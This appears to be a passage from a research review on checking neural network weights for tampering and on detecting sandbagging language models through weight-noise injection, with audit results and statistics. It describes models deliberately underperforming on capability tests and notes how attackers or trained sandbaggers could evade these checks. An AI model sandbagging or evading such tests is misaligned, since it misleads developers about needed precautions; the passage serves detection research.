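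Some systems use less storage. According to Karamat and colleagues, one method for image networks turns the last bit of each weight into a check bit and sets any weight that fails the check to zero. It kept accuracy above 85% at an error rate of 2 in 100,000 bits, but two flips in the same weight would pass the check. LM-Fix, a system for language models, runs a fixed test input and compares the result with a stored one. It repairs damaged weights from redundant data and uses up to 5% more memory. It misses flips that barely change the test result, and an attacker who knows the test input could look for such flips.

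### Where exact checks don't work

Analog chips are the hardest case for this view. Their cells never hold exactly the intended values, so an exact check would reject every chip. The owner can hash the digital weights before programming the chip, but any later check of the cells has to allow a margin of error, which an attacker can exploit. Yan and colleagues ruined ResNet-18 with changes that all stayed within the limit for ordinary programming errors, so a check with that margin would accept the altered weights.

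One reply is that the owner could regularly rewrite the cells from a verified digital copy, which removes both tampering and drift. The owner could also check the pattern of errors for signs of tampering. In the worst case found for LeNet, most weights had either not moved or moved to the limit, a pattern that ordinary programming noise would hardly ever produce. An attacker who knew about this test could probably find a less conspicuous change, though it might do less harm. The network would still need to tolerate the ordinary errors that remain after each rewrite. It would also need to tolerate errors in digital memory that runs at a low voltage to save energy, because an exact check would reject accidental errors as well as tampering.

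Defenders reply that, to catch attacks on program code, the check should cover the program as well as the weights and run somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as a separate chip. BitShield is an attempt to make the check work without that isolation.

The owner of a published model can't check other people's copies. A signature lets honest users confirm that they have the original, but someone who wants an altered model can ignore it. To stop that person, developers need safeguards that survive retraining, which a hash doesn't provide.

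### Noise as a test for hidden abilities

A valid signature also doesn't show how the signed model behaves. One concern is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability during a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which precautions a model needs, so a low score could lead them to take too few.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, propose looking for this with random weight noise. The tester adds Gaussian noise at several levels, repeats the test each time and computes

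ξ = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

An ordinary model usually gets worse as the noise increases. A sandbagging model may get better if the noise disrupts the mechanism that lowers its score before destroying the underlying ability. If a model scores 30% without noise and 45% at its best noise level, ξ is 1.5.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project, reproduced the main effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When a prompt told the model to underperform on GSM8K, adding noise raised its score for some random draws of the noise but not for others.

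A larger audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), found the method unreliable. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging models. After the contest, researchers who knew which models were sandbagging tried weight noise on those two, both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used a restricted kind of noise that changes the weights through small added matrices, so the test did not exactly repeat the original method.

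The average ξ was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both followed bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen a ξ of about 2 for models prompted to underperform, so the test works much better on prompted sandbagging than on trained sandbagging.

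Part of any increase may also be luck, because ξ uses the highest of several scores. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% at every noise level, and the tester tries ten levels with 100 fresh questions each. The best of the ten scores will be about 58% on average, which gives a ξ of about 1.15 even if the model has no hidden ability. Using the same questions at every noise level and averaging over many random draws both reduce this effect, but the repeated runs take a lot of compute when each task is long.

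The test also needs access to the weights, so an outside auditor who can only send queries can't use it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes this requirement in its review of detection methods. Someone who trains a model to underperform could probably defeat the test by adding noise to the weights during training, as model owners do to make watermarks last.

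Fine-tuning revealed much more in the same audit. Training on a single correct example from a task restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that task. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at uncovering hidden ability than at proving that a model had been sandbagging.
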